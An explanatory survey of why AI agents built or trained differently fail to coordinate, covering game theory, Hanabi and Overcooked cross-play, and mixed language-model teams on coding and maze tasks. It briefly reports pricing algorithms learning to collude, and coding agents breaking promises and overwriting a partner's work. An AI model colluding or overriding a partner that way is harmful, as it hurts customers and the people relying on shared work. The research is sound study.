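# Interactions between differently designed AI agents as a source of coordination failure

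## Kinds of difference between AI agents and kinds of coordination failure

An AI agent is a program that chooses and carries out actions towards a goal with little human direction. The term covers both simple pricing rules and language models (programs that learn from large amounts of text) that use tools such as a web browser or code editor. An agent acts for a principal, the person or organisation that deploys it. Agents from different makers increasingly interact in markets, negotiations and shared codebases, and an agent that works well alone can do badly with a partner that works differently.

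Jurcys and Fenwick (2026), in *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance*, give a hypothetical example from the licensing of creative work. The creator's agent offers a discount only after three refusals, but the buyer's agent walks away after two. These agents will never agree, even if both principals would have gained from a sale at the lower price. Each rule makes sense on its own, since holding out protects the full price against buyers who are bluffing, and leaving early saves time on sellers who will not lower their price. Jurcys and Fenwick point out that agents can run thousands of negotiations at once, so a mismatch like this could repeat many times before a person notices it.

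### Training, objectives and speed

Agents can differ in how their makers trained them, in the objectives they pursue and in how fast they act. Each difference can occur alone, but commercial agents often differ in all three ways at once, which makes it hard to say what caused a failure.

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes a driving experiment which shows that a difference in training is enough to cause a coordination failure. The experimenters took two copies of GPT-3.5, a long-outdated OpenAI model, and further trained one on the US rule of pulling to the right for an emergency vehicle and the other on the Indian rule of pulling to the left. Both copies had the same goal of clearing a path. They failed in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without the extra training. The experimenters created the conflict on purpose, so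 the result doesn't estimate how often real agents would get in each other's way.

Agents with identical training can have different objectives, as when one person tells a model to sell high and another tells the same model to buy low. *Heterogeneity in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Hu, Pu and colleagues, 2025) formally distinguishes differences in objective from differences in policy among agents that learn from rewards by trial and error. Two agents differ in objective if their reward functions differ in at least one situation. They differ in policy if they would respond differently to at least one identical observation, or if they can observe or do different things. Two agents that behave differently may therefore have the same objective, and an observer who sees only their behaviour cannot tell whether they do.

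Hu and colleagues do not give speed its own category among the five they define. Every agent in their model acts once per time step, but a real agent can move twice while another is still deciding. Anthropic's *Fast mode* documentation describes a setting that runs the same Claude model at up to 2.5 times the usual output speed, with no change in its capabilities. If two firms deployed the same model with the same instructions, the one that paid extra for fast mode would submit its offers sooner.

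How much differences in speed matter depends on the task. *ARE* (2025), a set of test environments for agents, has a mode in which every action takes one simulated second, regardless of how long the model actually needed. Comparing this mode with real response times isolates the effect of speed, which was large on tasks with deadlines. *Four Bridges* (2026) found a much smaller effect in a game of deception in which some players lack information that another has. Slower models got fewer turns and made their proposals later, but slowness was associated with only somewhat more deaths among uninformed players and with no particular outcome among informed ones. Speed should matter most where timing determines who gets what, as in the automated trading involved in flash crashes (very large price falls that mostly reverse within minutes).

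### Four games

Whether a difference causes harm also depends on the situation where the agents meet. Game theory describes such situations by their payoffs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* entry stresses that interacting choices can produce outcomes that none of the agents intended.

The central concept is the Nash equilibrium: a combination of choices from which no player can gain by changing only their own choice. If $u_i$ is player $i$'s payoff, $a_i^*$ that player's choice and $a_{-i}^*$ the choices of everyone else, then the combination is an equilibrium when

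$$u_i(a_i^*, a_{-i}^*) \geq u_i(a_i, a_{-i}^*)$$

for every player $i$ and every alternative $a_i$. An equilibrium is stable in this sense, but it need not be good for anyone. In the tables below, the row player receives the first number in each cell and the column player the second.

In a pure coordination game the players only have to match, like drivers choosing a side of the road.

| | Left | Right |
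|---|---|---|
| Left | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Right | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

Left–Left and Right–Right are both equilibria, and the payoffs give no reason to prefer either. The players need a convention, meaning one of several equally good ways of acting together that works only if everyone follows it. Players who choose at random match half the time.

A stag hunt adds risk. Two hunters can catch a stag together, or each can catch a hare alone.

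| | Stag | Hare |
|---|---|---|
| Stag | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| Hare | 3, 0 | 3, 3 |

Hunting the stag together and hunting hares separately are both equilibria, and both hunters prefer the stag. But if the other hunter joins with probability $p$, hunting the stag yields $4p$ on average and hunting hares yields 3, so the stag is the better choice only if $p$ exceeds three quarters. An agent that meets a stranger may well think $p$ is lower than that, and this doubt alone is enough to make it hunt hares, so neither agent gets the stag.

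In the prisoner's dilemma the trouble is temptation.

| | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| Defect | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, a player gets more by defecting whatever the other player does, 3 instead of 2 if the other cooperates and 1 instead of 0 if the other defects. Mutual defection is therefore the only equilibrium, although both players would be better off if both cooperated. Knowing exactly what the other player will do would help in the stag hunt, but it does not help here.

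Finally, an anti-coordination game rewards players for choosing differently. Two coding agents that should each repair a different file are in this position.

| | File A | File B |
|---|---|---|
| File A | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |
| File B | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |

Similarity hurts agents in this game because two identical programs with identical information and no source of randomness will pick the same file every time. *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (2026) found a related pattern in language models playing against copies of themselves. Knowing that the partner was a copy helped in coordination games and stag hunts, where copies tend to converge on the same choice, but hurt in anti-coordination games.

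The players' interests clearly conflict in the prisoner's dilemma, but not in the coordination and anti-coordination games above, where both players get the same payoff in every cell. In the stag hunt, the players agree on the best outcome, but a hunter who settles for a hare is no worse off when the other catches nothing.

Anti-coordination, in which agents must choose different actions, creates a conflict of interest when one role is worth more than the other. In *Decentralized Anti-coordination Through Multi-agent Learning*, Cigler and Faltings discuss two players who compete for a resource that only one can use at a time. Letting one player have it is efficient but unfair. The equilibrium in which both choose at random treats them equally, but it is inefficient because they sometimes clash or both wait. Suppose that going first is worth 2, waiting while the other player goes first is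 worth 1, and both get nothing if they make the same choice. In the random equilibrium, each player tries to go first with probability 2/3 and gets 2/3 on average, which is less than the 1 a player would get by always waiting while the other goes first.

### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

Hammond and colleagues classify failures in groups of agents by whether people want the agents to cooperate and whether the agents share a goal. Miscoordination is a failure to cooperate among agents with the same goal. Their goals must be identical, as when two agents win or lose as a team, and not merely symmetric, as when each wants to win a prize for itself. Conflict occurs among agents whose goals overlap only in part. It includes any outcome that could be improved for one agent without making another worse off, so an overfished lake counts as well as a war. Collusion is cooperation that people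 do not want, typically because it harms someone outside the group.

Collusion should be treated separately from other coordination failures because the agents coordinate successfully but harm others. In a prisoner's dilemma between two shops, "cooperate" could mean keeping prices high. Mutual cooperation gives the shops their best joint result, but their customers, who are not in the payoff table, pay more. In experiments, pricing algorithms have sometimes learned to collude in this way. Better coordination is therefore not good in itself, and a difference between agents that breaks up a cartel may do some good.

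The line between miscoordination and conflict is less clear. A buyer and a seller want different prices, so on the strict definition the failed licence sale is a conflict, although nobody clashed and both sides lost a deal they would have accepted. Jurcys and Fenwick classify it as miscoordination, which seems more natural. In this broader sense, miscoordination is any failure to reach an achievable outcome that all parties prefer, while conflict is a costly clash between agents whose goals are at least partly opposed. Some cases, such as mutual defection, fit both descriptions, but mutual defection is driven by opposed incentives, which better communication alone would not remove.

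Hammond and colleagues thought that miscoordination would tend to shrink as agents became better at communicating and at reasoning about each other, but that more capable agents could make conflict and collusion worse. More recent evidence on miscoordination is less encouraging. In *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026) tested language models in small cooperative games where the players had no prior agreement. They found that neither greater capability nor more reasoning effort reliably improved coordination.

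### Separating a mismatch from a weak partner

When agents from different makers fail together, the difference between them is an obvious suspect. But one of them may simply be bad at the task, and would have dragged down any team. To tell these cases apart, researchers compare self-play, in which an agent works with a copy of itself, with cross-play, in which it works with an agent that someone built or trained separately. Hayler and colleagues define the cross-play score of agents $i$ and $j$ as

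$$X_{ij} = \frac{V_{ij} + V_{ji}}{2}$$

where $V_{ij}$ is the pair's average score when agent $i$ takes the first role and agent $j$ the second, and $V_{ji}$ is their average score with the roles swapped. The formula averages over both ways of handing out the roles, because a pair may do well one way round and badly the other.

For larger groups, the corresponding measure is the mixed-group difference. A uniform group consists of agents with the same model or algorithm; a mixed group combines agents that differ. If $S$ is a group's score, the mixed-group difference is

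$$D = S(1,2,\dots,n) - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} S(i,i,\dots,i)$$

or, in words, the score of the mixed group minus the average score of the same agents in uniform groups. A negative value means that mixing hurt. Some invented scores out of 100 show how much depends on the comparison:

| Pair | Scores in uniform pairs | Mixed score | Minus best | Minus average | Minus worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
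| Strong and weak | 90 and 50 | 70 | −20 | 0 | +20 |
| Two strong, mismatched | 90 and 90 | 30 | −60 | −60 | −60 |
| Strong and weak, partly mismatched | 90 and 50 | 60 | −30 | −10 | +10 |

The strong agent scores 90 with its copy and 70 with a stranger. The average shows that the whole loss comes from the stranger being a weak partner, though an observer who knew only those two scores would probably blame the pairing. In the bottom row, the same result counts as a large loss, a small loss or a gain, depending on the baseline.

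Someone who can choose every member of a mixed team should compare its score with that of the best uniform group, because they could use copies of the strongest model instead. Someone who must work with whatever agent the other side sends learns more from a comparison with the average across uniform groups. A mixed team's score is hardest to explain by weak agents alone when it falls below that of the worst uniform group.

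Real results show the same ambiguity. *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning* (2026) paired Grok 3 Mini with o4-mini in Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players cannot see their own cards. The models averaged 14.9 and 11.3 respectively in self-play, and the mixed teams scored between the two. This suggests that the weaker partner lowered the score, rather than a mismatch between the models, though the evidence is preliminary. *Benchmarking Open-Ended Multi-Agent Coordination in Language Agents* (Tessera, Szecsenyi and colleagues, 2026) uses the mixed-group difference in a survival game for teams of three. In uniform teams, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Gemma 4 31B earned 17.5%, 4.2% and 8.8% of the possible reward for coordination, or 10.2% on average. A mixed team of the three models earned about 7.3%, which was below both the uniform teams' average and the best uniform team's score, but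 above the score of the GPT-5.4 team.

Even the ranking of the uniform teams can change with the task. *Collective Emergent Alignment* (2026) compared a mixed team, made up of one copy of a weak model and two copies of another, with uniform teams of each model. The mixed team did worse than the uniform team of the first model and better than that of the second on the MuSiQue question set, but the reverse was true on 2Wiki. Reporting only one of these comparisons could have made mixing look either helpful or harmful.

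The average baseline can mislead because it assumes that each member contributes in proportion to its ability. In some tasks, the result is only as good as the worst step, as when one faulty component stops a program from running. Agents that score 90 and 50 in uniform pairs would then score 50 together, and the mixed-group difference would be −20 even without any mismatch. If one good answer is enough, the same pair would score 90 and the difference would be +20. *Is a team only as strong as its weakest link?* (2026) studies the first case by replacing members of a uniform software team with a less capable model. This design measures the effect of a weak member, but the replacement is also a different model, so the measured effect could include a mismatch.

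Only a comparison with uniform teams can show how much of a mixed team's shortfall comes from the differences between its models. *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* (Pappu, El and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes weak synergy, in which a team beats the average of its members' solo scores, from strong synergy, in which it at least matches the best member. On five benchmarks, mixed teams of models up to GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 fell 6.3% to 41.1% short of their best member. Discussion itself may cause part of such a shortfall, for instance when agents compromise between a right answer and a wrong one, and copies of a single model can do that too.

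Uniform groups are not a neutral baseline either. Hayler and colleagues note that makers may tune a model to work well with copies of itself, since many products already split a task among several instances of one model. A gap between self-play and cross-play may then partly reflect that the model was trained to work with its copies but not with other models. Someone connecting two different agents would still face the same loss in performance, but the remedy might be to train them with unfamiliar partners rather than to choose more similar agents.

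## How separate training produces incompatible conventions

The experimenters had taught opposite rules to the two driving models that failed to clear a path for an emergency vehicle. Agents can also pick up clashing rules that nobody taught them, even if their makers run the same training program. The usual cause is self-play, in which one program controls every player on a team during training and strengthens whatever earns the team a reward. Makers often train teams this way in reinforcement learning, where agents learn from rewards by trial and error.

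### Ten levers

*"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) uses a simple game to illustrate the problem. Two players who cannot communicate each pull one of ten levers. If they pull the same lever, they receive its payoff, and otherwise they get nothing. Nine levers pay 1 and the tenth pays 0.9. The nine have no labels that both players could use, so only the tenth stands out.

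Suppose a program trains two players together on a game with ten levers, where they earn a payoff only if both pull the same lever. Nine levers pay 1 and the tenth pays 0.9. Both players start by pulling levers almost at random. A lever's expected payoff is its payoff times the probability that the partner pulls it too, so at first this is about 0.1 for each of the nine levers and 0.09 for the tenth. If both players happen to pull lever 4 a few times, training makes them more likely to pull it again. Once each pulls it with probability 0.15, its expected payoff is 0.15 and every other lever's is less than 0.1, so training makes both players favor lever 4 even more. Eventually they pull it every time and earn 1, and neither can gain by switching. A second run with different random numbers is just as likely to end at lever 7.

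Each pair earns the maximum payoff when its members play together. But players from different runs match only when both runs settled on the same one of the nine levers, so their average payoff is 1/9, or about 0.11. They could have earned 0.9 by both choosing the tenth lever, but training that maximises a team's own score favours the levers that pay 1. In the experiment, self-play agents earned 1 with their training partners and failed to coordinate with agents from other runs.

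### Agreeing on a method of training

Hu, Lerer and colleagues use the term zero-shot coordination for the problem of getting agents built separately by different designers to work together without practicing together first. The designers cannot agree on what the agents will do in a particular game, but they can agree beforehand on a general training method. Hu, Lerer and colleagues propose a method called Other-Play.

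It relies on symmetries, meaning ways of relabelling a game that leave everything but the names unchanged. Swapping levers 4 and 7 is a symmetry, whereas swapping lever 4 with the 0.9 lever is not, because the payoffs differ. Let $J(\pi^1, \pi^2)$ be the average score of two players who follow policies $\pi^1$ and $\pi^2$, and let $\Phi$ be the set of all symmetries. Self-play looks for the policies with the highest $J(\pi^1, \pi^2)$. Other-Play instead maximises

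$$\mathbb{E}_{\phi \sim \Phi}\left[J(\pi^1, \phi(\pi^2))\right]$$

which is the average score when a random symmetry $\phi$ has relabelled the partner's policy. In practice, the program shuffles the labels separately for each player before every training game. One player's "lever 4" may then be any of the nine levers to the other, so a private habit of pulling lever 4 no longer pays.

If both players pull the 0.9 lever with probability $q$ and otherwise pull one of the nine, their average payoff under Other-Play is

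$$0.9q^2 + \frac{(1-q)^2}{9}$$

This is 0.11 at $q = 0$ and 0.9 at $q = 1$, and it never exceeds 0.9 in between. The best policy is therefore to always pull the distinguishable lever, and the Other-Play agents in the experiment did so, both in training and with partners they had not trained with.

Hu, Lerer and colleagues also argue that if one designer uses Other-Play, the other can do no better than to use it too. *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2021) describes their proof as informal and restates the question more exactly as which algorithm to recommend to players of a random game who share no labels. Even if both designers use Other-Play, they have to know the game's symmetries in advance, although *Expected Return Symmetries* (2025) showed that a program can learn useful ones. Several policies can also be equally good under Other-Play and still be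 incompatible with each other.

Designers who agree on a method will still write different code. Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026), in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, tested whether this matters by building 22 versions of Other-Play with different network types and training settings. They discarded 11 versions whose agents played poorly even with their own training partners. Agents from the remaining versions averaged 4.85 points with partners from a different version and 4.89 with separately trained partners from the same version. The small difference is encouraging, but the test covers only one method and one cooperative game, Yokai, and assumes that all designers chose Other-Play.

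### Hanabi and Overcooked

The lever game is artificial, but the same thing happens in the card game Hanabi. Players build five coloured stacks of cards in order, for up to 25 points, and each player sees everyone's cards except their own. They share a limited supply of hints, each of which points out all the cards of one colour or number in a partner's hand. Three wrong plays end the game. A hint can convey much more than its literal content if both players share a code.

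In 2020, Hu, Lerer and colleagues trained 12 agents with SAD, then the best reinforcement-learning method for Hanabi. The agents averaged 23.97 points in self-play and 2.52 in cross-play because their conventions were incompatible. For example, one agent hinted a certain colour to mean "discard your first card", but its partner took the hint to mean "play your second card". Other-Play, which shuffled the five colours during training, raised the cross-play score to 15.32 while barely lowering the self-play score. Adding a task in which agents predicted whether a card was playable raised the cross-play score to 22.07.

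Some private codes remained after the colours were shuffled. One agent used a hint of any colour to mean "play your fifth card", so exchanging the colours did not change the meaning. Other-Play still helped with human partners. Twenty members of a board game club averaged 15.75 points with an Other-Play agent and 9.15 with a self-play agent.

Overcooked, a video game in which two cooks prepare and serve soup together, gave similar results at first. Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, found that self-play agents did very well with copies of themselves and much worse with a program that imitated human players. In a ring-shaped kitchen, the agents usually expected everyone to walk in the same direction, either clockwise or anticlockwise, and kept bumping into people who went the other way. Agents trained with a model of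 human play did better with real people in three of the five kitchens and about as well in the other two.

Later work suggests that most of this loss arose because the agents met situations they had not seen in training, rather than because their conventions clashed. Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025), in *OvercookedV2*, trained agents in the same five kitchens and measured their scores with themselves and with each other. They then repeated the training from a wider range of starting situations, collected from games between different agents. Each agent still trained only with its own partner, so separately trained agents had no chance to agree on conventions.

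| Kitchen | Self-play | Cross-play | Self-play, varied starts | Cross-play, varied starts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 259 | 257 | 259 | 255 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 278 | 278 | 277 | 276 |
| Coordination Ring | 214 | 96 | 269 | 198 |
| Forced Coordination | 199 | 138 | 200 | 193 |
| Counter Circuit | 163 | 59 | 184 | 140 |

Two kitchens showed almost no gap initially, and varying the starting states greatly reduced the gap in the other three. Many agents had failed because an unfamiliar partner's slightly different movements led them into situations they had never seen. A low cross-play score therefore does not prove that two agents follow incompatible conventions.

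Gessler and colleagues then built kitchens where conventions do matter, because only one cook can see which recipe to prepare. In one of these, self-play agents scored 154 with their own partners and −55 with unfamiliar ones. Varied starts raised the score with unfamiliar partners only to −17, while Other-Play agents reached 4. No method they tested closed the gap in any of the new kitchens.

### Later remedies

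One remedy is to train an agent with many different partners, so that no single convention works with all of them. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) generated partners with different conventions and trained an agent on all of them. In a user study in Overcooked's ring-shaped kitchen, this was the only agent tested that beat the average score of an expert human partner. However, training with varied partners can weaken an agent's play and only partly solve the problem. In the recipe kitchen just described, an agent trained with a population of partners scored 46 with strangers, the best result there, but only 64 in self-play. Its score dropped less with strangers partly because it was a weaker player to begin with.

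Off-belief learning is designed to keep agents from developing private codes. During training, the agent interprets its partner's past moves as if the partner had chosen them at random, so it infers from a red hint only which cards are red. *Off-Belief Learning* (2021) contrasts this with "secretive" codes in which, for example, a red hint means "play the second card". Further rounds of training can add conventions to the literal meanings, and separate runs tend to add similar ones because they all start from the same base.

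Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2025), in *High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs*, obtained even better results from ordinary self-play by rewarding agents more strongly for acting randomly during training. In the lever game, such a reward would keep a few lucky pulls of lever 4 from leading the agents to choose it more and more often. After training, each agent takes the action to which its policy gives the highest probability. The table gives average scores in two-player Hanabi, with the off-belief learning scores as reported by Forkel and colleagues.

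| Training method | Self-play | Cross-play |
|---|---|---|
| SAD (2020) | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| SAD with Other-Play (2020) | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| SAD with Other-Play and card prediction (2020) | 24.06 | 22.07 |
| Off-belief learning (2021) | 24.10 | 23.76 |
| Ordinary self-play, little randomness (2025) | 24.51 | 15.45 |
| Ordinary self-play, more randomness (2025) | 24.48 | 24.45 |

The rows are not strictly comparable, since the 2020 agents also differed in network design. Even so, separately trained agents can now play two-player Hanabi about as well with each other as with themselves. Added randomness had an even larger effect with four players, raising the cross-play score from 0.31 to 24.10. In Yokai, however, agents became compatible only when there was too much randomness for them to learn to play well.

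Varying the training task can also help, even if the partner stays the same. In *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination*, Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025) trained agents by self-play across a vast number of randomly generated kitchens. In the five original kitchens, which these agents had never seen, they worked better with new partners than specialists trained in those kitchens did. In 100 further kitchens, the specialists scored zero. Jha and colleagues suggest that varied kitchens teach general habits, such as getting out of the way, and their agents did collide with people less often than the others. But given what Gessler and colleagues found, much of the gain may come from having seen more situations. When people played with the agents in two of the original kitchens, a specialist earned the highest score, but people preferred working with the agents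 trained across many kitchens.

Most of these methods produce a fixed policy and test it on partners trained the same way. Companies that build agents for a market usually haven't agreed to train them the same way. Their situation is closer to ad hoc teamwork, a problem that Stone and colleagues set out in 2010, in which an agent joins teammates it did not train with and has to learn their habits and abilities while working with them. For example, a robot might join an existing group of robots to play football. Such an agent needs time and some feedback to adapt. Two coding agents that share a project for a week have plenty of both, unlike two lever-pullers who meet only once.

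### Language models and shared text

Unlike the Hanabi agents of 2020, which started from nothing, language models were trained on much of the same human writing, and this might give them common conventions. The results in *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning* fit this idea. Its mixed teams combined one copy of Grok 3 Mini, the stronger model, with one to four copies of o4-mini. They scored between the two uniform teams, and their scores did not collapse the way those of SAD agents had. Even when Grok 3 Mini took only one turn in five, it raised the score by about 1.7 points.

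There are other explanations. Even the better uniform team scored far below the SAD agents, which reached almost 24 points by relying heavily on private codes. Models that use few such codes can lose fewer points when paired with an unfamiliar partner. The scoring also reduced the penalty for failure, because a team that ran out of lives kept the points it had earned. And the experiment tested only one pair of models, both now outdated, which received the same instructions and kept notes in the same format. In the survival game described earlier, mixing newer models did lower the score.

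Hayler and colleagues tested more directly whether shared text leads to shared conventions. In one of their small games, models wrote programs for both players and independently chose the same convention, matching letters to numbers in order, so that A meant 1 and C meant 2. Their programs worked together almost perfectly. Older methods for zero-shot coordination ignore the meaning of labels and would have produced a safe but lower payoff. In another game, in which players had to link hints to related objects, models that chose each move directly did as well as people and used the same strategies.

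But text often suggests more than one convention. In a game called Cat and Dog, one player sees an animal and can switch on a light to tell the other which it is. A correct guess earns the pair 10 points, and a wrong guess loses them 10. The first player can also give up 5 points to show the animal directly, which guarantees the pair a total of 5. Gemini 3 Pro used the light to mean "cat", while GPT-5.2 took it to mean "dog", and each described its choice as the usual or natural one. Mixed pairs scored well below the guaranteed 5 points.

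Programs that models wrote for the same game failed in a similar way. Some put "cat" before "dog" and "on" before "off", so they matched "cat" with "on". Others treated "off" as 0 and "on" as 1, so they put "off" first and matched it with "cat". Alphabetical order would not be a safe rule either, because it varies by language. In German, *Hund* (dog) comes before *Katze* (cat).

In a variant of the lever game, one lever pays slightly more than the rest, and another has a big red arrow pointing at it. Claude Opus 4.5 chose the lever with the arrow in all six runs, while Gemini 3 Pro reliably chose the one with the higher payoff. Both are sensible ways to find a lever that a stranger might also pick, but they lead the two models to different levers.

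The same difficulty appeared when Hayler and colleagues had models play a smaller version of Hanabi. Most failures came from mismatched assumptions about conventions. Often the player receiving a hint assumed the Good Touch Principle, a Hanabi convention that every hinted card is meant to be played, but the player giving the hint had not followed it.

When Hayler and colleagues told models playing Cat and Dog that their partner was an identical copy, coordination got worse, although models with a stable sense of what is natural should at least agree with their own copies. GPT-5.2 went from paying to show the animal in about 75% of games to doing so in only about 5%. In the rest, it switched on the light whichever animal it saw, so the signal carried no information. Newer models were not consistently better, and GPT-5.6 Sol chose the safe option far less often than GPT-5.2.

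Shared text therefore seems to help most when it points clearly to one answer and little when several seem natural. Neither study varied how much training text two models shared, so the evidence that shared pretraining prevents the collapse seen in older agents is indirect.

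## Mixed teams of language models on shared tasks

Unlike the players in Cat and Dog, most language models in use can talk to each other, so two models with different habits could notice a mismatch and agree on one way of doing things. But even copies of the same model often work together badly.

### Copies of one model

*CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu et al., 2026) tests pairs of coding agents on 652 tasks from 12 open-source software libraries. The agents in a pair each add a different feature to the same program. Each edits its own copy of the code and cannot see its partner's, but they can message each other at any time. A script then merges their changes and runs the tests for both features, and the pair succeeds only if all the tests pass. The features are always compatible, because programmers first wrote a version of the code that contains them all. But in about three quarters of the tasks,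 the reference solutions for the two features conflict when merged, so the agents have to coordinate.

Pairs of GPT-5 agents and pairs of Claude Sonnet 4.5 agents, both 2025 models, succeeded at about 25% of the tasks. A single agent that wrote both features succeeded about twice as often. Each pair consisted of two copies of the same model, so differences in design cannot explain the pairs' lower success rate.

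The agents spent up to a fifth of their steps on messages. These reduced merge conflicts, particularly if an agent began with a plan. Of the runs that began this way, 29.4% ended in a conflict, compared with 51.5% of the others. But pairs that could talk did not succeed significantly more often than pairs that could not. Khatua and colleagues explain this by distinguishing where to edit from what to write. In one failed run, the agents divided up the lines correctly but never discussed which parameter values their code should use.

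Khatua and colleagues closely read 50 failed runs. In 42% of them, an agent received a clear account of its partner's work and then proceeded as if that work did not exist. In another 32%, an agent broke a promise or made one that its partner could not check. In the remaining 26%, the agents communicated poorly, for instance by leaving questions unanswered. Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* (2026) quotes an agent that warned its partner that they would have a merge conflict if the partner also added the first agent's code. The partner replied that it would add the complete section, including that code, and overwrote the first agent's work.

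Khatua and colleagues suspect that training is partly to blame because it teaches models to doubt claims they cannot check. That is sensible with users who may try to mislead them, but it can also make a model doubt a partner's report about its own copy of the code, which the model cannot see. The researchers did not test this explanation.

Newer models still do worse in teams than alone. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) tested teams of four agents, each trying to get one user's bug fix into a shared program before a deadline, with too little testing capacity for all four. Teams of Claude Opus 5 agents achieved 81% of the best possible value, while a single Opus 5 agent serving all four users achieved 92%. For Claude Sonnet 5, the figures were 78% and 93%. Opus 5 teams reached about 97% once every agent knew the order of priority, so much of the loss came from merging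 the fixes in a poor order. But each agent served a different user, so competing requests may also have contributed.

More communication did not always help these newer models either. In a task about booking urgent patients into a full clinic calendar, Opus 5 teams succeeded in 69.5% of cases when the agents could message each other and in 81.0% when they could not. The teams without messaging still shared a calendar and patient notes, which may have given them most of the information they needed.

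Copies of the same agent can fail to coordinate because they are alike. Hayler and colleagues describe a video in which two Waymo cars meet at a narrow passage and each waits for the other to go first. Such caution works well with human drivers, who usually take the chance to go, but two equally cautious cars block each other. Copies can also behave differently. When Hayler and colleagues had the same model write programs for a game in separate runs, the programs often followed incompatible strategies.

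### Half a maze each

In *The Collaboration Gap*, Davidson, Fourney and colleagues (2026) tested uniform and mixed pairs of agents on the same task. The two agents receive maps of the same six-by-six maze, each with about half of the cells hidden. Together the maps show every cell. The agents must agree on each move before it counts, and they can make only one move at a time. They have no rules for how to describe the maze or who should lead.

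A separate model reads the conversation and extracts the route that the agents agreed on. The pair's score is

$$\frac{a-b}{a}$$

where $a$ is the length of the shortest route from start to goal and $b$ is the distance that remains from the last valid position. A pair that stops two steps short of the goal in a maze with an eight-step route scores 0.75.

Davidson and colleagues tested 32 models, all from 2025 or earlier. Nearly every model did worse when paired with a copy of itself than when working alone with both halves of the map. The drop tended to be largest for distilled models, which are trained to imitate larger ones.

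A central difficulty is grounding, or establishing that both parties mean the same thing by their words, symbols or coordinates. In one conversation between two copies of Grok 3, the first copy gave the row before the column without saying so, and the second gave the column before the row. The start at (1,1) and the goal at (5,5) are written the same either way, so neither copy noticed. The first copy proposed moving right to (1,2), which was clear. The second copy's map showed a wall directly below the start, in row 2 and column 1, which it reported as a wall at (1,2), so it rejected the safe move and suggested going down. The first copy agreed, having wrongly listed the cell below the start as clear even though its own map hid that cell, and both copies then treated a move into a wall as safe.

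Even two copies of the same model can pick different conventions if their instructions leave the choice open and neither states which one it is using. Agents from different makers could easily make the same mistake.

Davidson and colleagues measured grounding more generally by having language models check about 2,600 conversations for whether the agents agreed on the start and goal, shared their maps and combined them. Pairs that did more of this scored higher, with a correlation of 0.69 across 53 pairings. Planning more than three moves ahead was also associated with higher scores, but only among pairs that had done some grounding first. The analysis adjusted for model strength, but it cannot fully rule out that more capable models are simply better at both grounding and mazes.

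### Who speaks first

OpenAI's o3 and the smaller GPT-4.1 mini scored 0.77 together in the maze when o3 spoke first and 0.62 when GPT-4.1 mini did. When paired with a copy of itself, o3 opened by explaining its coordinate system, listing every cell it could see and asking for the missing ones. GPT-4.1 mini explained what the symbols meant but did not propose a way to name positions.

The model that spoke second tended to copy the one that spoke first. In one conversation, GPT-4.1 mini began by suggesting a step to the right, and o3 agreed and proposed another. o3 mentioned a coordinate system but never tried to piece together the whole map, as it had when paired with a copy of itself. GPT-4.1 mini likewise adopted o3's conventions when o3 went first. Imitation can remove a mismatch between two models, but it may leave the pair using the worse of their two methods.

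Davidson and colleagues turned this into a remedy they call relay inference. In its shortest version, o3 writes the opening message to GPT-4.1 mini, and a second copy of GPT-4.1 mini then takes o3's place for the rest of the conversation. This raised the score well above that of two unaided GPT-4.1 mini agents, and the method also worked with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. When o3 wrote its message, it had seen only half the maze, so it could not have given away the solution. The message helped mainly by establishing how to describe positions. A shared message standard might do the same without a stronger model.

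Switching o3 in later helped less, and the benefit shrank the longer the two weak models had already talked. A company that cannot choose its partner's agent may therefore gain more from using a strong model for the first message than from switching to one later.

### Gains and losses from mixing

The table gives the mixed-group difference for four pairs, with the mixed scores averaged over both speaking orders.

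| Pair | Uniform scores | Uniform average | First-named opens | Second-named opens | Mixed average | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3, GPT-4.1 mini | 0.88, 0.39 | 0.635 | 0.77 | 0.62 | 0.695 | +0.060 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.48, 0.76 | 0.620 | 0.68 | 0.86 | 0.770 | +0.150 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, GPT-4.1 mini | 0.36, 0.39 | 0.375 | 0.32 | 0.28 | 0.300 | −0.075 |
| Grok 3, GPT-4.1 mini | 0.41, 0.39 | 0.400 | 0.42 | 0.16 | 0.290 | −0.110 |

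When paired together, o3 and GPT-4.1 mini scored higher than their average score when each was paired with a copy of itself, but lower than o3 did with its own copy. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and GPT-4.1 mini scored lower together than either did with its own copy.

Davidson and colleagues give scores in both orders for 33 pairs of different models. By the same calculation, mixing raised the score in 16 pairs and lowered it in 16, with an average difference of about +0.01. The remaining pair, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4.1, appears twice with different scores, giving a difference of either zero or −0.06. Many of the other differences are no larger than this 0.06 gap, so they could also be due to chance.

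Still, mixing tended to lower the score when a pair included a weak model and raise it otherwise. Davidson and colleagues rate four of the models as weak. Mixing lowered the score in 11 of the 14 pairs with at least one of these models. Among the 16 pairs without a weak model, leaving aside three pairs of Cohere models, it raised the score in 12. This pattern was identified only after the results were known and needs a new test, but it suggests that the weaker partner's ability matters more than whether the two models differ.

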